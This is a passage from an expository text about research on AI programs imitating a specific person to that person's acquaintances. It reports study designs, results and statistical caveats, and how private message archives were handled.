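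The researchers first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. The judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which does not differ significantly from guessing. The three closest groups had the most extreme results. The closest group got every round wrong, and the other two got every round right. Close friends know each other's habits well enough to both recognise and fake them.

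They then built a program to impersonate the paper's lead author. He collected 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations on six platforms, including Facebook Messenger, iMessage and Tinder, from 2013 to 2024. He had written about 169,000 of them (38.9%). If his messages averaged seven words, like those in the game, they contain about 1.2 million words, roughly half the maximum possible word count of Persona-Chat. At that rate, he would need thousands of years to write enough text to train a neural network of the 2010s.

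The program therefore used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could already converse, and looked up relevant passages in his messages instead of learning to write from them, a method known as retrieval. Software cut the archive into chunks of about 500 tokens. Whenever somebody sent a message, the program compared the chat so far with every chunk and put the 50 closest in meaning into the model's prompt. These took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens. The rest held his results on a 120-question personality test, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and instructions such as not to use bullet points.

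The prompt did not mention a judge, a rival or any need to deceive. The program waited before replying and then typed at 40 words a minute, so each reply took about 25 seconds, which allows 24 messages in ten minutes. People playing themselves in the earlier study had averaged 23 messages.

Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part in the test. When the program competed against one of his friends, with both pretending to be him, judges chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author, they chose him in 13 of 20. These results are consistent with a plausible ranking in which the author is most like himself, followed by the program and then his friends. They are also consistent with chance, since a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as 7 of 10 about 34% of the time and 13 of 20 about 26% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues point this out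 themselves and base their argument on the design of the game.

A larger sample would not solve the other problem. If close friends can barely recognise each other in a conversation about an elephant, a program may do about as well as a person only because the conversation gives little evidence of who is speaking. Colby's experiment with RANDOM-PARRY had the same problem.

Guo, Zhu and Ye (2026) got a clearer result from a similar archive in *Individual Turing Test*. They built several imitators from more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages, then showed people a set of possible replies and asked which one most plausibly came from the volunteer. None of the methods passed when the volunteer's acquaintances judged, but the imitators did much better when the judges were strangers.

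When a chatbot imitates a particular person, a stranger can judge only whether a reply sounds like something that sort of person would write, which the model has learned from the writing of millions of other people. An acquaintance also knows what this person would write, and the model can learn that only from the person's own words. More English text would probably do little to help it convince an acquaintance.

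The two main ways to use such a small archive are to fine-tune a model on the messages or to have an unmodified model look them up, as Wellyanto and colleagues did. Their paper summarises the two closest projects. IMPersona, in which people who knew somebody chatted with a single partner and judged whether it was human, found that fine-tuning beat prompting. The Individual Turing Test found that fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods that looked up messages or kept a memory did better on personal opinions and preferences.

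These findings are compatible because a person's style appears in every message, so even a modest archive contains thousands of examples of how they spell, joke or say goodbye. They may have mentioned their opinion of a particular film only once. One message among 169,000 will barely change a model's parameters, but a search can find it. Guo and colleagues also tried combining fine-tuning with retrieval or memory, but the combinations did not pass with acquaintances either.

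Adding facts about a person does not always help a model much. Wellyanto and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues, who tested models that each had more than 500 survey answers from one person. Across 164 measures, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.20 with that person's own, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models did only modestly better than one without any information about the person.

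Private messages also belong to more than one person. The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game involved 2,949 people besides the author, and his replies often make little sense without their messages. He removed their names, took out sensitive conversations by hand and let none of his colleagues see the raw messages. The team destroyed the processed archive when the study ended, and Google has retired the version of the model they used, so nobody can run the same test again.
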